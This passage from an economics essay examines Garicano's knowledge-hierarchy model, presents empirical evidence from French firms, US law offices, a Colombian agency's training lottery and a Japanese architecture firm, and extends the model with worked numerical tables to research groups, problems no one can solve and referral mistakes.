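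Economists and operations researchers had included waiting in models of hierarchy before Garicano wrote. Keren and Levhari (1979), in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, minimised the sum of wages and the cost of slow decisions. They found that spans should get wider toward the bottom, probably because there are few managers near the top, so adding more there to speed up decisions costs little. The spans differ less between layers as speed becomes more important relative to wages, and are equal if wages don't matter at all. Garicano's exponential solution, by contrast, always has the same span at every layer. Beckmann (1982), in *A Production Function for Organizations Doing Case Work*, treated average delay as a measure of work quality and used a simple queue to find the most cost-effective span. He illustrated the method with figures from a welfare agency but didn't test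 it.

Chen and colleagues find that an organisation reaches a given average speed at the lowest wage bill when each level's ratio of busy to idle time is proportional to the square root of its wage. If an attending earns four times as much as a resident, and residents are busy two hours for each idle one, the attending should be busy four hours for each idle one. Residents should be idle for a larger share of their time because their idle hours cost less. This assumes that a minute's delay is equally harmful at every level, which is doubtful on a ward, where the cases that reach the attending may also be the most urgent.

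Waiting is also a reason to have fewer layers, because a task that needs a top expert must first pass through the layers below. Beggs (2001), in *Queues and Hierarchies*, weighed this delay against the savings from letting less skilled workers handle most tasks. In the example, if every layer of experts is 75% busy, a question takes 72 minutes at the first layer and another 72 at the second, so the rarest problems take longest to reach someone who can solve them. Garicano's rule that juniors should always ask the nearest layer first saves expert time, but when delay is very harmful, it can be better to send an obviously unusual case straight to the top.

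### When juniors decide whether to ask

Garicano's juniors refer a problem only when they can't solve it, and failing to solve it does no harm beyond the lost output. Operations researchers have studied a more realistic junior, called a "gatekeeper", such as a family doctor who can treat a patient or refer them to a specialist. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) introduced a model in which the gatekeeper first makes a diagnosis and may then attempt treatment. The chance of success falls as the problem gets more complex, with no sharp line between problems the gatekeeper can and can't solve.

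The best referral rate depends on how bad a failure is as well as on how complex the problems are. Suppose a referral takes half an hour of a specialist's time and a failed treatment does as much damage as losing two hours of it. If we ignore the gatekeeper's own time, the gatekeeper should refer whenever the chance of failure is above 25%. If a failure does as much damage as losing five hours, the threshold drops to 10%, so more patients go to the specialist and each specialist can support fewer gatekeepers. Two organisations with equally knowledgeable juniors can therefore need quite different numbers of juniors per expert because mistakes are more dangerous in one of them.

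Juniors' referral rates also change from day to day, and can rise when juniors are busy. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2017) used records from a maternity hospital, where midwives deliver babies themselves or call in specialists. When each midwife had more patients, the midwives referred more cases to specialists and gave fewer epidurals, which take up a lot of their time, to women with straightforward labours. In the example with 10.1 juniors per expert, the expert is busy 90% of the time at a referral rate of 30%. If pressure raises the rate to 35%, the juniors ask about 3.5 questions an hour, more than the 3.3 the expert can answer, and the queue keeps growing until the pressure eases. With 5.6 juniors, the same increase only lengthens the average wait from 18 minutes to about 26.

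An organisation can monitor its experts' queue and give juniors more of the work when the queue gets long. Baccara, Lee and Yariv, in *Task Allocation and On-the-job Training*, model an organisation in which senior staff and trainees both serve clients. They find that monitoring the seniors' queue always improves overall welfare but may reduce training.

A junior may also need a long time to realise that a problem is too hard. Bimpikis and Markakis, in *Learning and Hierarchies in Service Systems*, built a model around this difficulty. Junior staff can complete easy tasks but never hard ones, and the two look the same on arrival. The junior's only clue is how long the task is taking. If a share p0 of tasks is easy, and P(E > t) is the chance that an easy task takes longer than t, then after working for time t without finishing, the junior should believe the task is easy with probability

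p0 × P(E > t) / (p0 × P(E > t) + 1 − p0).

Suppose 90% of tasks are easy, and easy tasks take an hour on average, with exponentially distributed times. If a junior has worked on a task without success, the chance that it is easy is still 55% after two hours and 31% after three. The longer juniors try before giving up, the fewer easy tasks they send to senior staff, but the more hours they waste on hard ones.

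In Bimpikis and Markakis's numerical experiments, being unable to recognise hard tasks on arrival reduced the number of tasks an organisation could handle by 30% to 90%. The loss was greatest when a few easy tasks took extremely long, because a slow easy task then looks much like a hard one. Part of the loss arose because senior staff in this model must restart referred tasks, whereas Garicano's experts only explain the solution. But juniors would waste hours on tasks they later refer in either model.

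Bimpikis and Markakis also let the organisation choose its staff and how much to train the juniors. The cheapest design either sends every task to a junior first or has no juniors at all. In one case, training costs rise steadily with skill and tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard. An organisation that could recognise a task's difficulty on arrival would then employ equal numbers of juniors and seniors. One that couldn't should employ twice as many seniors and no juniors, and its costs would be up to a third higher. When training costs rose more steeply at high skill levels, juniors were still worth employing, but the organisation needed 50% more staff in total. These results count only the cost of staff and training, and Bimpikis and Markakis note that sending everything to juniors first may no longer be best if the organisation also cares how long tasks take on average.

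## What the evidence from firms shows

Few firms record who asked whom for help, so economists have tested the model mostly with other data, such as pay, job titles and hours. From these data we can tell whether firms are pyramids and whether they change as the model predicts. It is harder to tell whether the people at the top are there because they know more, because somebody has to watch the others, or because they have the power to claim a larger share of the income.

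### Pay when a firm adds a layer

The largest test, *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2012), covers French manufacturing from 2002 to 2007. It combines firms' balance sheets with employers' reports on occupations, hours and pay. About 457,000 of the 553,125 firm-years (one firm in one year) in the balance sheets remained after matching and cleaning, and these firms produced about 91% of the sector's value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services).

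Caliendo and his co-authors sorted employees into up to four layers by official job category. Clerks and blue-collar workers form the bottom layer, followed by supervisors, senior staff, and directors and owners who draw a wage. Median hourly pay rises from about 15 euros in the bottom layer to 22, 36 and 55 euros in the layers above. Most firms are pyramids, in which each layer works at least as many hours as the one above it. This is true of 85% of two-layer firms but only 54% of four-layer firms.

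In the version of the model with one person at the top, growth makes juniors more knowledgeable unless the firm adds a layer. If pay reflects knowledge, pay in the existing layers should therefore rise when a firm grows without adding a layer and fall when it adds one.

Bottom-layer pay also seems to be lower in firms with more layers, but the average for one-layer firms is a poor guide to the typical small firm. According to Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, one-layer firms paid 27.17 euros an hour on average, while the bottom layer earned 18.15 euros in two-layer firms and 16.91 in three-layer firms. In the 2012 draft, one-layer firms paid 29.44 euros on average but the median was only 17.08, because a few firms with extremely high pay raised the average. In addition, the only layer in 13% of one-layer firms wasn't the bottom one.

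Following the same firms over time is a better test, since it removes the effect of lasting differences between them. Each year about 13% of firms added a layer. After adjustment for the general trend in wages, average pay in these firms' existing layers fell by about 13%, and it rose by a similar amount in firms that dropped a layer. Firms that grew without changing their number of layers raised pay in every layer. The table gives the change in average pay when a firm adds one layer, converted from the logarithms that Caliendo and colleagues report.

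| Firm grows from | Bottom layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer to two | −12% | | |
| Two layers to three | −4% | −22% | |
| Three layers to four | −1% | −5% | −17% |

Pay falls most for the people just below the new manager. The model predicts this too, because the new manager's knowledge substitutes most closely for theirs. Many other theories of wages predict that growing firms pay everyone more, for instance because workers bargain for a share of the higher profits.

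Promotions could produce the same pattern, however. Suppose a firm has four workers who earn 15 euros an hour and one who earns 25. If the firm makes the fifth worker a supervisor, average pay in the bottom layer drops from 17 euros to 15, or by 12%, although nobody earns less or knows less. This effect would also be largest just below the new layer if that is where new managers usually come from. To separate the two explanations, we would need to follow individual people as well as the averages for each layer.

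When firms added a layer, the lower existing layers in most cases grew proportionally more than the upper ones, contrary to one of the theory's predictions. The upper layers were supposed to grow more because everyone now knows less and each expert can support fewer people. Caliendo and colleagues suggest that firms may take longer to hire knowledgeable people, or that some firms kept growing after they had added the layer. The findings on pay have held up better. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg mention a Swedish study that found many of the same patterns, as had unfinished work in Denmark and Portugal by 2014.

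### Who works with whom in law offices

Law offices are easier to study than manufacturers, whose payrolls don't show which workers a manager helps. In a law office, the associates, who are salaried lawyers, work for a small number of partners, who own the business. *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2016) used 1992 census data from 9,283 American law offices on how many partners and associates they had and what the associates earned. The offices averaged only 0.6 associates per partner, and even those with at least one associate averaged one per partner.

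In the two-layer model with differences in ability, the best experts work with the best juniors, and those of middling ability work alone. The law offices fit this well. Garicano and Hubbard found that offices with better-paid partners also had better-paid associates, and more of them per partner, after controlling for the field of law and the size of the local market. Associates generally earned less than partners who had no associates, and those partners earned less than partners who had some.

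But pay is an imperfect measure of ability here too. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg acknowledge that an office with plenty of local business might pay everyone well and hire more associates even if its lawyers were no better than others. They also note an exception in very large cities, where associates at large firms sometimes earn more than independent lawyers.

Garicano and Hubbard went on to estimate how much output the lawyers would lose if they could not divide their work by difficulty. They assume that a partner with n associates can apply the partner's knowledge to

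(1 + n)^θ

units of lawyers' time. If θ were 1, no time would be lost to coordination. The lower θ is, the more time the lawyers spend coordinating.

The census didn't measure θ, so they inferred it from hiring. A partner should keep hiring until one more associate brings in only as much as that associate costs. Under their assumptions, θ then equals the cost of one more associate divided by revenue per lawyer. They estimated θ at 0.71 for general practice, so a first associate increases the time to which the partner's knowledge applies by 64% instead of doubling it.

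For example, an office with one partner, one associate and revenue of $247,000 per lawyer, the average among offices with associates, brings in $494,000. Without the associate, the partner would bring in $494,000 / 2^0.71, or about $302,000. The associate earns about $62,000 and presumably would have left if he or she could produce more alone. Working separately, the two would therefore bring in at most $364,000, so the hierarchy raises their output by about 36%.

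Across all the offices, including those without associates, revenue per lawyer was $227,000. It would have been at most $175,000 if everyone had worked separately, so hierarchy raises lawyers' output by an estimated 30% or more. The figure would be 40% if hiring better associates raised wages ten times as fast as Garicano and Hubbard estimated.

The 30% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, because nobody observed these offices without a hierarchy. The model assumes that partners hire the most profitable number of associates and that clients stay with the same office. Garicano and Hubbard point out that if partners couldn't delegate, clients would take more care to bring each case to the right lawyer, which would recover some of the loss. The calculation also attributes a partner's high revenue to knowledge. A partner might instead have a famous name or control access to a valuable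 client, and profit from associates who need little help.

θ ranges from about 0.50 for lawyers who bring negligence claims to 0.87 for corporate lawyers. An earlier version of the paper, *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2007), described the overall effect as "substantial but not dramatic", because lawyers' problems are diverse and the solutions are usually customised. Somebody has to spend time on each case, and explaining an unfamiliar one to a partner also takes time. Both points are at least as true of research.

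*Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, which uses the same census, found that in larger markets more lawyers worked in hierarchies and each partner had more associates. Lawyers who specialised in one field showed the same pattern. A small field may therefore have small teams because it has too little work of any one kind to keep a specialist's juniors busy.

### When asking or looking things up gets easier

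The model predicts that technology moves decisions up the hierarchy when it makes asking easier, and down when it makes looking things up easier. *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with ambassadors and nurses. Ambassadors once decided on war and peace because asking the government at home took too long, and they lost that power when communication improved. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor, because information is easier to get.

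They tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. Their survey asked how much plant managers could decide about investment, hiring, new products and sales without headquarters, and how much control workers had over their tasks and pace of work. They combined the answers with commercial data on each firm's software. For information tools, they looked at enterprise resource planning systems, which give plant managers up-to-date figures on orders, stocks and finances, and computer-aided design and manufacturing tools, which help workers solve production problems. For communication tools, they looked at intranets, which are firms' internal computer networks.

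The results were in the predicted directions. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with planning systems, and workers had more in firms with design and manufacturing tools. Both had less in firms with intranets. Plant managers also had wider spans in firms with the information tools, but intranets had no clear relationship with span. The intranet result agrees with the earlier example, in which halving the helping cost barely changed the span.

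A firm that wants to centralise might buy an intranet for that reason, so Bloom and colleagues looked for differences in technology that firms had not chosen. They used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the first major supplier of planning systems began, because firms nearby were more likely to adopt these systems. They also used telecommunications regulation, which makes networks more expensive in some countries and matters most to industries that rely on them. The results became stronger with these measures, and in the 2013 version of the paper Bloom and colleagues conclude that the results support a causal interpretation. In a later survey, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg write that the study makes no causal claim for its mechanism. Their caution seems right, because firms near Walldorf may also differ from distant ones in how they train and trust their staff.

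Even if the technologies did cause the changes, they may not have done so for the reason Garicano's model gives. An intranet makes it easier for employees to ask headquarters questions, but it also makes it easier for headquarters to give orders and check that people follow them. Bloom and colleagues favour the explanation based on knowledge but accept that incentives, automation and coordination may also matter.

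### A lottery for training

The most direct evidence comes from a Colombian government agency that chose staff for training by lottery. *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations* (Espinosa and Stanton, 2022, revised 2025) uses data on both how well people did their work and how often they emailed one another. The agency had 526 frontline workers and 129 managers. In late 2018 it gave 63 of the frontline workers 120 hours of training, mostly in legal analysis, legal writing and topics specific to their jobs.

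A separate unit set everyone's weekly goals and scored how well they met them. Managers had their own goals, such as planning investigations and filing audit reports, and their scores didn't depend on how their subordinates performed. Espinosa and Stanton compared twelve weeks in the spring of 2018 with the same weeks in 2019.

| | Average score in 2018 | Average score in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained workers | 71.9% | 78.5% |
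| Untrained workers | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| Managers | 70.8% | 73.0% |

Trained workers sent managers 74% fewer emails than the year before, or about 62% fewer after allowing for a general decline in email. Managers who had received the most email from these workers before the training gained the most, with scores rising by about 5.5 percentage points in the top quarter and hardly changing in the bottom quarter.

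The lottery makes the result for trained workers convincing. The result for managers is weaker because nobody assigned managers to trained workers at random, and every manager had received some email from them. Managers who were unusually busy with questions in 2018 might have had a quieter 2019 anyway. Espinosa and Stanton therefore also used the share of each manager's frontline email that came from trained workers, which is less sensitive to a busy year. They attribute 0.8 to 5 points of improvement to the training, depending on the measure. They mostly use 1 point, which is sensible given that the average manager improved by only 2.2.

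A version of Garicano's model fitted to these data implies that before the training, frontline workers could handle only about 20% of their tasks without help and managers could solve about 84%. A question took a manager about a tenth of the time a worker needed for a task, so h was about 0.1. By the simple span formula, a manager who only answered questions could support about 12 such workers. The agency had about four per manager, because managers had their own work to do. Trained workers could handle about 70% of their tasks alone.

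Nobody timed the questions, so the estimates depend on a strong assumption that a manager's score equals the share of time left after helping. If a manager missed goals for any other reason, the model counts the shortfall as time spent on questions.

By this model, about 45% of the training's benefit came from the managers' freed time, even with the cautious figure of 1 point. An organisation that measured only the trainees' own work would have missed this. But Espinosa and Stanton value the managers' work by assuming that the agency had already chosen the cheapest mix of staff and knowledge for what it produced. This is doubtful for a public body with fixed pay bands and very little turnover, so the 45% estimate is less certain than the fall in email.

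The training also led untrained workers in the lower of the two frontline pay bands to email trained colleagues more often, and the trained workers became an informal layer between them and the managers. The untrained workers' scores didn't improve measurably, but managers probably had fewer questions to answer. A trained worker who spends a lot of time helping others could even complete fewer tasks than before while the organisation does better overall.

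### Knowledge, monitoring or power?

Much of the French evidence would look the same if supervisors mainly monitored workers. A firm that adds a manager can monitor the people below more closely, so it may no longer need to pay them extra to make them afraid of losing their jobs. Pay would then fall most among the people the new manager monitors, as it did in France. Caliendo and colleagues argue that their results contradict theories in which firms pay extra to motivate workers, but their argument applies only to versions in which growth leaves supervision unchanged.

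Power is just as hard to rule out with payroll data, because people with authority can often secure higher pay, whatever they know. The French study defines its layers by job category and uses pay to measure knowledge, so a firm whose directors took more of the money would look like one whose directors knew more. The same problem arises in law offices, where the partners own the firm and set the associates' pay.

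The Colombian agency provides a better test because the workers' knowledge changed while the number of managers and the formal structure stayed the same. Managers received fewer questions and got more of their own work done, even though they had the same number of people to watch. This is hard to explain if they had spent their time mainly on watching people. In a later survey, 85% of respondents among the workers said that supervision had not changed. Pay followed a fixed schedule, so managers couldn't use their position to raise their wages. Untrained workers also took questions to trained colleagues who had no authority over them, which they would have had little reason to do if workers ask managers questions only because they must.

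Managers still spent some of their time authorising work. In a smaller survey in 2024, staff said that about half of their emails asked for or gave help, and that 30% were requests for authorisation. In the earlier survey, frontline workers had said that 74% of their email requests to higher layers involved asking for help. If that is right, a 62% fall in all email to managers means that trained workers either almost stopped asking for help or also sent fewer messages of other kinds. Perhaps managers trusted them to do more without permission. Espinosa and Stanton couldn't check this because they had no access to the content of the emails.

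My reading of this evidence would be too generous if it treated one agency as typical. 

### Work that resembles research

None of these studies covers a research group. The French firms made physical goods, the lawyers had clients who paid for answers, and an independent unit in the Colombian agency could score each week's work. In all three settings, experienced people could solve most of what juniors brought them. The evidence supports the model under those conditions, but it doesn't show what happens when the experts are stuck too.

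Espinosa and Stanton describe a 2023 study by Adhvaryu and colleagues of a car manufacturer that trained its line workers to handle new products. The firm ended up with fewer layers, and the explanation offered is that senior people need to be close to the production line to help quickly while the work is changing.

Architects are closer to researchers, since much of their work is creative and each project is different. In *The Management of Knowledge Work*, Dessein, Lo and colleagues (2024) studied monthly records of hours from 2004 to 2016 at a Japanese firm with hundreds of architects. The firm divides projects into jobs, such as the initial design or the construction documents, and gives each job a manager and a team of typically up to ten members.

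Managers' hours peaked at the start of a job, before the team's, and then fell, more steeply for creative design than for routine documentation. Managers also put in more of their time early when the client was new or the site was far away. The early peak suggests that they did not mainly answer questions from architects who were stuck, since we would then expect their hours to peak with the team's or afterwards.

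Dessein and colleagues conclude that the managers' main job is coordination. They work out what the client needs, decide what has to be done, assign the work, and adjust the plan when something changes. Monitoring seems to matter little, since the architects can easily show which parts of a design are theirs. When managers were busy with other jobs and spent less time at the start, their teams worked longer hours. Jobs on which managers spent more or less time than predicted also cost more and earned less, although a difficult client could cause both the unusual hours and the extra cost.

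The managers may have spent some of the early hours answering questions, which are probably most common when a project is new. Still, the order of work differs from that in Garicano's model, because these managers helped define the problem before most of the team's work began. If research is similar, an experienced researcher who waits for juniors' questions is helping too late, and should spend more time at the start choosing a problem and dividing it into parts that juniors can work on.

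## What happens when most problems are exceptions

Espinosa and Stanton estimate that most of the problems the Colombian agency's frontline workers faced before their training were exceptions, yet the agency functioned. A hierarchy can evidently cope with juniors who know very little, and we can use Garicano's formulas to calculate what it gains by doing so. In the table, the helping cost stays at 0.3 while the ratio of predictability to learning cost falls.

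| λ/c | Span | Referral rate | Output per head | Output per head, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.2 | 30% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 64% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 2.13 | 3.3 | 100% | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 100% | 0.37 | 0 |

As the work becomes less predictable, each expert supports fewer juniors and everyone produces less. But people who work alone lose much more output, so the hierarchy's advantage grows from 0.11 in the top row to 0.37 in the bottom row.

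### When juniors should learn nothing

The referral rate is 1/(h × s), where s is the span, so it reaches 100% when the span has fallen to 1/h. Since s = λ/c − ln h, this happens when

λ/c = 1/h + ln h.

With h at 0.3, the threshold is 3.33 − 1.20 = 2.13. At that point, even the most common problem comes up so rarely that a junior does better to ask about it every time than to learn it. In *Organizing Growth*, a paper on how organisation affects economic growth, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2007) assume that λ/c is above this threshold, so everyone in their model learns something.

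Juniors who know nothing still have work to do. In a clinic for undiagnosed illness, a junior doctor would take the patient's history, describe the case to an expert and carry out whatever treatment the expert suggests. The expert needs 0.3 hours for each question, so can hear 3.3 questions an hour. The span can't fall below this, because the juniors are already referring every problem.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's assumption rules out anything below the threshold, but we can still solve their equations there by setting the juniors' knowledge to zero. The bottom row of the table comes from our calculation, not theirs. When λ/c is 1, no knowledge is worth learning for someone working alone, and they produce nothing. An expert can use the same knowledge 3.3 times as often, which makes it worth learning. The hierarchy's advantage peaks at about 0.40, when λ/c is around 1.4, and disappears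 when λ/c falls to 0.3, where even an expert would have nothing worth learning.

The threshold also depends on how long questions take. If a question takes a tenth of the time a junior spends on a problem, juniors should learn nothing once λ/c falls below 7.7. At that threshold, someone working alone would learn to solve 87% of problems, so the work is not especially unusual. Juniors may therefore know almost nothing because questions take little time.

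### Why the hierarchy's advantage grows

When λ/c is 2.13, people working alone learn to solve 53% of problems. Learning uses up the equivalent of 0.35 solved problems an hour, about two thirds of what they produce, leaving a net output of 0.18.

In the hierarchy, 30% of people only answer questions, so there are 0.70 problems per person. With no limit on the number of layers, each problem reaches someone who can solve it. The juniors do no learning, and the experts' learning uses up the equivalent of 0.17 solved problems per person, which leaves a net output of 0.53.

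This saving is possible only if the knowledge exists for someone to learn and the expert can pass on an answer in much less time than it takes to work on the problem.

### Answers that nobody has found yet

The learning cost c applies only to knowledge that can already be learned. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg distinguish learning to use a current technology, which they call "exploitation", from creating a new one, which they call "innovation". People in their model invest in the two separately.

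In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model, even exploiting a new technology takes time. When the technology arrives, people have nobody to ask, so they learn to solve the most common problems and throw the rest away. In the next period, some people notice that valuable problems are being wasted and specialise in solving them. A period later, others specialise in the problems these experts still can't solve. The hierarchy gains at most one layer per period. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg give two reasons for the delay. First, nobody can know in advance which kinds of expertise will matter. Experts in internet marketing, for example, appeared only after the internet did. Second, advanced specialists need people below them who can ask the right questions, so radiologists who specialise in one kind of tumour have to come after ordinary radiologists.

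Their equations give the output per head at each stage, again with h at 0.3.

| λ/c | Nobody to ask | One layer of experts | Unlimited layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2.13 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

A field without experts produces most of its potential output when work is predictable, but only a third in the least predictable case. A new field therefore loses the most from not yet having a hierarchy when its work is unpredictable. The first layer of experts brings most of the gain in every row, which is reassuring for small organisations that will never have a third or fourth layer.

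All of this assumes that people who notice an unsolved problem can learn to solve it at cost c. Suppose that 1 patient in 50 has a condition that no doctor can treat. Once someone finds a treatment, a doctor might learn it in a day, and the formulas include only that day. The search for it may take years, and nobody knows beforehand whether a treatment is possible. Nobody can apply Garicano's rule for how much to learn when both the cost and the benefit are unknown.

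The advantage in the tables also comes entirely from using the same knowledge many times. An expert who discovers the treatment can use it for every fiftieth patient and teach it to others, so the work of finding it is spread over many cases. If the discovery applies to only one patient, all that work goes into a single case, and a hierarchy of juniors doesn't reduce it.

Answering questions also takes time away from an expert's own research. When juniors know nothing and h is 0.3, each junior takes up 30% of an expert's day, so an expert who wants to keep half the day for research can support only about 1.7 of them, even before allowing for waiting time. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg find a similar conflict in whole economies. In their model, easier communication always makes people better off, but when people place little value on the future, it can slow or stop growth because it makes existing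 knowledge more profitable to exploit. The result doesn't carry over directly to a research group, but an experienced researcher who is easy to reach faces much the same temptation, since answering a question brings a result today and research may bring none for years.

### Explaining an unfamiliar problem

Garicano's h is the same for every question, but in practice unusual problems probably take longer to explain, partly because people have no good words for them. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2006) studies two people who can learn only a limited number of words for the problems one has to describe to the other. One example is a family doctor referring a patient to a specialist. The vaguer the referral, the longer the specialist needs to find out what is wrong.

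In the simplest version there are three possible problems and only two words. The best code has a precise word for the most common problem, which comes up with probability p, and one vague word for the other two. If the specialist has to check every possibility that a word covers, the average number of checks is

p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − p.

The average is 1.2 checks if p is 0.8 and 1.6 if p is 0.4. Crémer and colleagues show that, in general, the best code uses precise words for frequent problems and vague words for rare ones, and that diagnosis takes more effort as the work becomes less predictable. In a knowledge hierarchy, the rare problems are the ones that reach the expert, so h should be higher for them than for the work as a whole.

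*Broad Terms and Organizational Codes* (Sobel, 2016) has a different model of costly communication, in which organisations need not use precise words for frequent events and vague ones for rare events. But there is practical evidence that technical problems can be hard to explain, whatever words people have for them.

Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, calls information "sticky" when it is costly to get it to the person who needs it in a form that person can use. He cites Teece's study of 26 international projects in which one firm or site passed a technology to another. Passing on the know-how accounted for 19% of a project's total cost on average, with a range of 2% to 59%. These figures show how much the cost of explaining can vary, even when one side already has a technology that works. They are not estimates of h, because they don't measure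 an expert's time per question.

Asking an expert for help is even harder when nobody knows which details matter. In the 1970s, a scientist explained to the sociologist Harry Collins why it was hard to copy a gravity wave detector. The critical detail might be how the builder glued on the transducers, and the builder might forget to mention that his technician always weighed them down with a copy of *Physical Review*. A junior whose detector doesn't work won't know to ask about the journal.

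Tyre and von Hippel studied 27 failures of machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers who designed the machines worked in a laboratory two to three hours' drive from the plant. They would watch the machine fail, run tests, take the results back to the laboratory, and often find they needed to return for more. The work moved between the two places about twice per problem on average, and up to seven times. No piece of information was very hard to move, but the engineers couldn't tell which pieces they needed until they had tried something.

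An unfamiliar problem can thus take several rounds of questions. If it takes three rounds at 0.3 each, its helping cost h is 0.9. Suppose juniors refer 64% of their problems, as they do when λ/c is 4, and half of these need three rounds while the rest need one. The average h is then 0.6, and the span falls from 5.2 to 2.6.

The next table shows what happens as h approaches one for every question. The calculation needs only the equations above, but neither Garicano nor Crémer and colleagues make it. It assumes that λ/c is 2.13, juniors know nothing, and one expert has learned to solve 70% of problems. Output is net of learning costs.

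| Helping cost | Juniors per expert | Output of the whole team | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.77 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Expert working alone | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

When h is one, the expert and the junior together produce only what the expert would produce alone. The hierarchy has no advantage even if the organisation can choose what everyone learns, because ln h is zero and Garicano's formula for output per head becomes the same as the formula for working alone.

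If explaining takes that long, it makes more sense to solve the problem where the information is. Von Hippel found that problem-solving tends to move there, and the designers in his study drove to the plant. Sometimes the person who met the problem should solve it. *Economics of Product Development by Users* argues that specialists get better at a type of problem by solving many of them, which is a reason to take problems to specialists, but that local information is hard to move, which is a reason to leave the work with users. In a research group, this could mean that the expert works through the problem with the junior, or that the junior gets a few months to become the expert on it.

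### Scarce experts or scarce money

Output per head is the right measure for an organisation that can train as many experts as it likes. An organisation that has one expert and can't get another should care more about output per expert, so it should have a larger team.

Suppose λ/c is 4, h is 0.3, and the expert can solve the problems the juniors can't, up to a total of 90% of all problems. Garicano's formulas let us compare teaching the juniors to solve 36% of problems, the best amount when people are free to take either job, with teaching them to solve 75%, the amount they would learn if they worked alone.

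| | Juniors solve 36% | Juniors solve 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors per expert | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| Output per expert | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Output per head | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The better-trained juniors nearly double what the expert's team produces, but each person produces about 15% less, because 13 people have now learned things that come up rarely. The smaller team is therefore better for a funder with a fixed budget for salaries and training, while the larger one is better for a field with plenty of money and very few experts.

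But somebody has to be able to teach the juniors to solve those extra problems. If the juniors can't usefully learn anything in advance, the span stays at 1/h, and a larger team only means a longer queue for the expert. The team can then produce more only if the expert learns to solve more problems or each question takes less time.

### When the experts are stuck too

Garicano's exponential solution does not allow for problems that no one can solve. Under his assumptions, such problems would waste a lot of time, because every expert who hears one would spend time on it without solving it.

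Suppose that of every 100 patients at the clinic for undiagnosed illness, residents can treat 20, the fellow another 15 and the attending another 5. Nobody can treat the other 60. The residents ask the fellow about 80 patients, and the fellow asks the attending about the remaining 65. At 0.3 hours each, these 145 questions take 43.5 hours of the experts' time, including 36 hours on the 60 patients whom neither can help. The two experts treat 20 patients, so the total comes to more than two hours for each patient they treat.

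Each expert could see patients directly instead. Unlike Garicano's experts, real doctors also know the common problems, so the comparison has to allow for that. If an expert can solve a share q of the questions juniors ask and a share z of new problems, an hour of answering solves q/h problems and an hour of seeing patients solves z. Answering is worthwhile only if

q > h × z.

| | Share of questions solved (q) | Patients treated per hour of answering | Patients treated per hour of seeing new ones |
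|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow | 19% | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Attending | 8% | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The fellow should answer questions even though four out of five get no solution. The attending, the most knowledgeable person in the clinic, should stop taking questions and see new patients, because the fellow has already handled most of the cases in which the attending's knowledge would help. The attending would be unable to diagnose most of the cases that remain.

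That confirmation may be useful in research. A junior who learns that the best people in the field have failed to solve a problem can stop searching the literature for an answer and start looking for a new one. In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's account of new technologies, people decide what to specialise in by seeing which problems remain unsolved. The formulas above omit this benefit, so they may underrate an expert who answers few questions but knows which ones are open. The benefit would still not justify repeatedly asking that expert about the same open problem.

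### Problems too rare to staff for

Some problems have solutions but come up too seldom for one organisation to employ anyone who knows them. Garicano's organisations take these to outside consultants. Each layer of experts passes on one in s of its questions and is s times smaller than the layer below. If the organisation has P juniors and a single person at the top, the share of problems that nobody inside can solve is therefore about

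1/(s × h × P).

An organisation with 100 juniors would send 0.3% of its problems to outsiders when λ/c is 10 and 1% when it is 2.13. Small organisations depend on outsiders far more. One expert with a full team of juniors would send out about 3% of the team's problems when λ/c is 10, 12% when it is 4, and 30% when it is 2.13.

Multiplying the formula by P gives the number of problems that leave the organisation each hour, 1/(s × h), which doesn't depend on the organisation's size. Each question takes a consultant h hours, so these problems fill a fraction 1/s of the consultant's working day. A consultant would therefore need about 11 client organisations to stay busy when λ/c is 10, but only about 3 when it is 2.13. In very unpredictable work, a few small groups could keep a shared expert fully occupied.

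Sharing an expert is difficult if each group's problems depend on local details. Von Hippel cites a study by Mowery and Rosenberg of projects that three large American contract research firms carried out between 1900 and 1940. Most of the projects needed little knowledge specific to the client, and Mowery and Rosenberg inferred that clients kept projects that needed more of it in their own laboratories. A consultant must also know something that the client's experts don't. If the clinic sent its 60 untreatable patients to a consultant who couldn't treat them either, it would use another 18 hours of expert time without treating anyone.

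## How juniors know what to pass up, and how anyone knows it is solved

In Garicano's model, juniors see at once whether they have solved a problem, so the model leaves out wrong solutions that people believe are right. Real juniors sometimes refer problems they could have solved, keep problems they can't solve, or accept a wrong answer. A consultant who can't treat a patient wastes expert time, but a wrong treatment that everybody believes in can do more harm.

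In the ward example, residents can treat 80 of every 100 patients, the fellow another 15 and the attending another 3. Each question takes ten minutes. The table shows the effect of each kind of mistake separately.

| Per 100 patients | Expert time | Patients treated | Patients the ward believes it has treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 250 minutes | 98 | 98 |
| Residents also refer 10 patients they could have treated | 350 minutes | 98 | 98 |
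| Residents mistake 5 of the fellow's cases for routine ones | 200 minutes | 93 | 98 |
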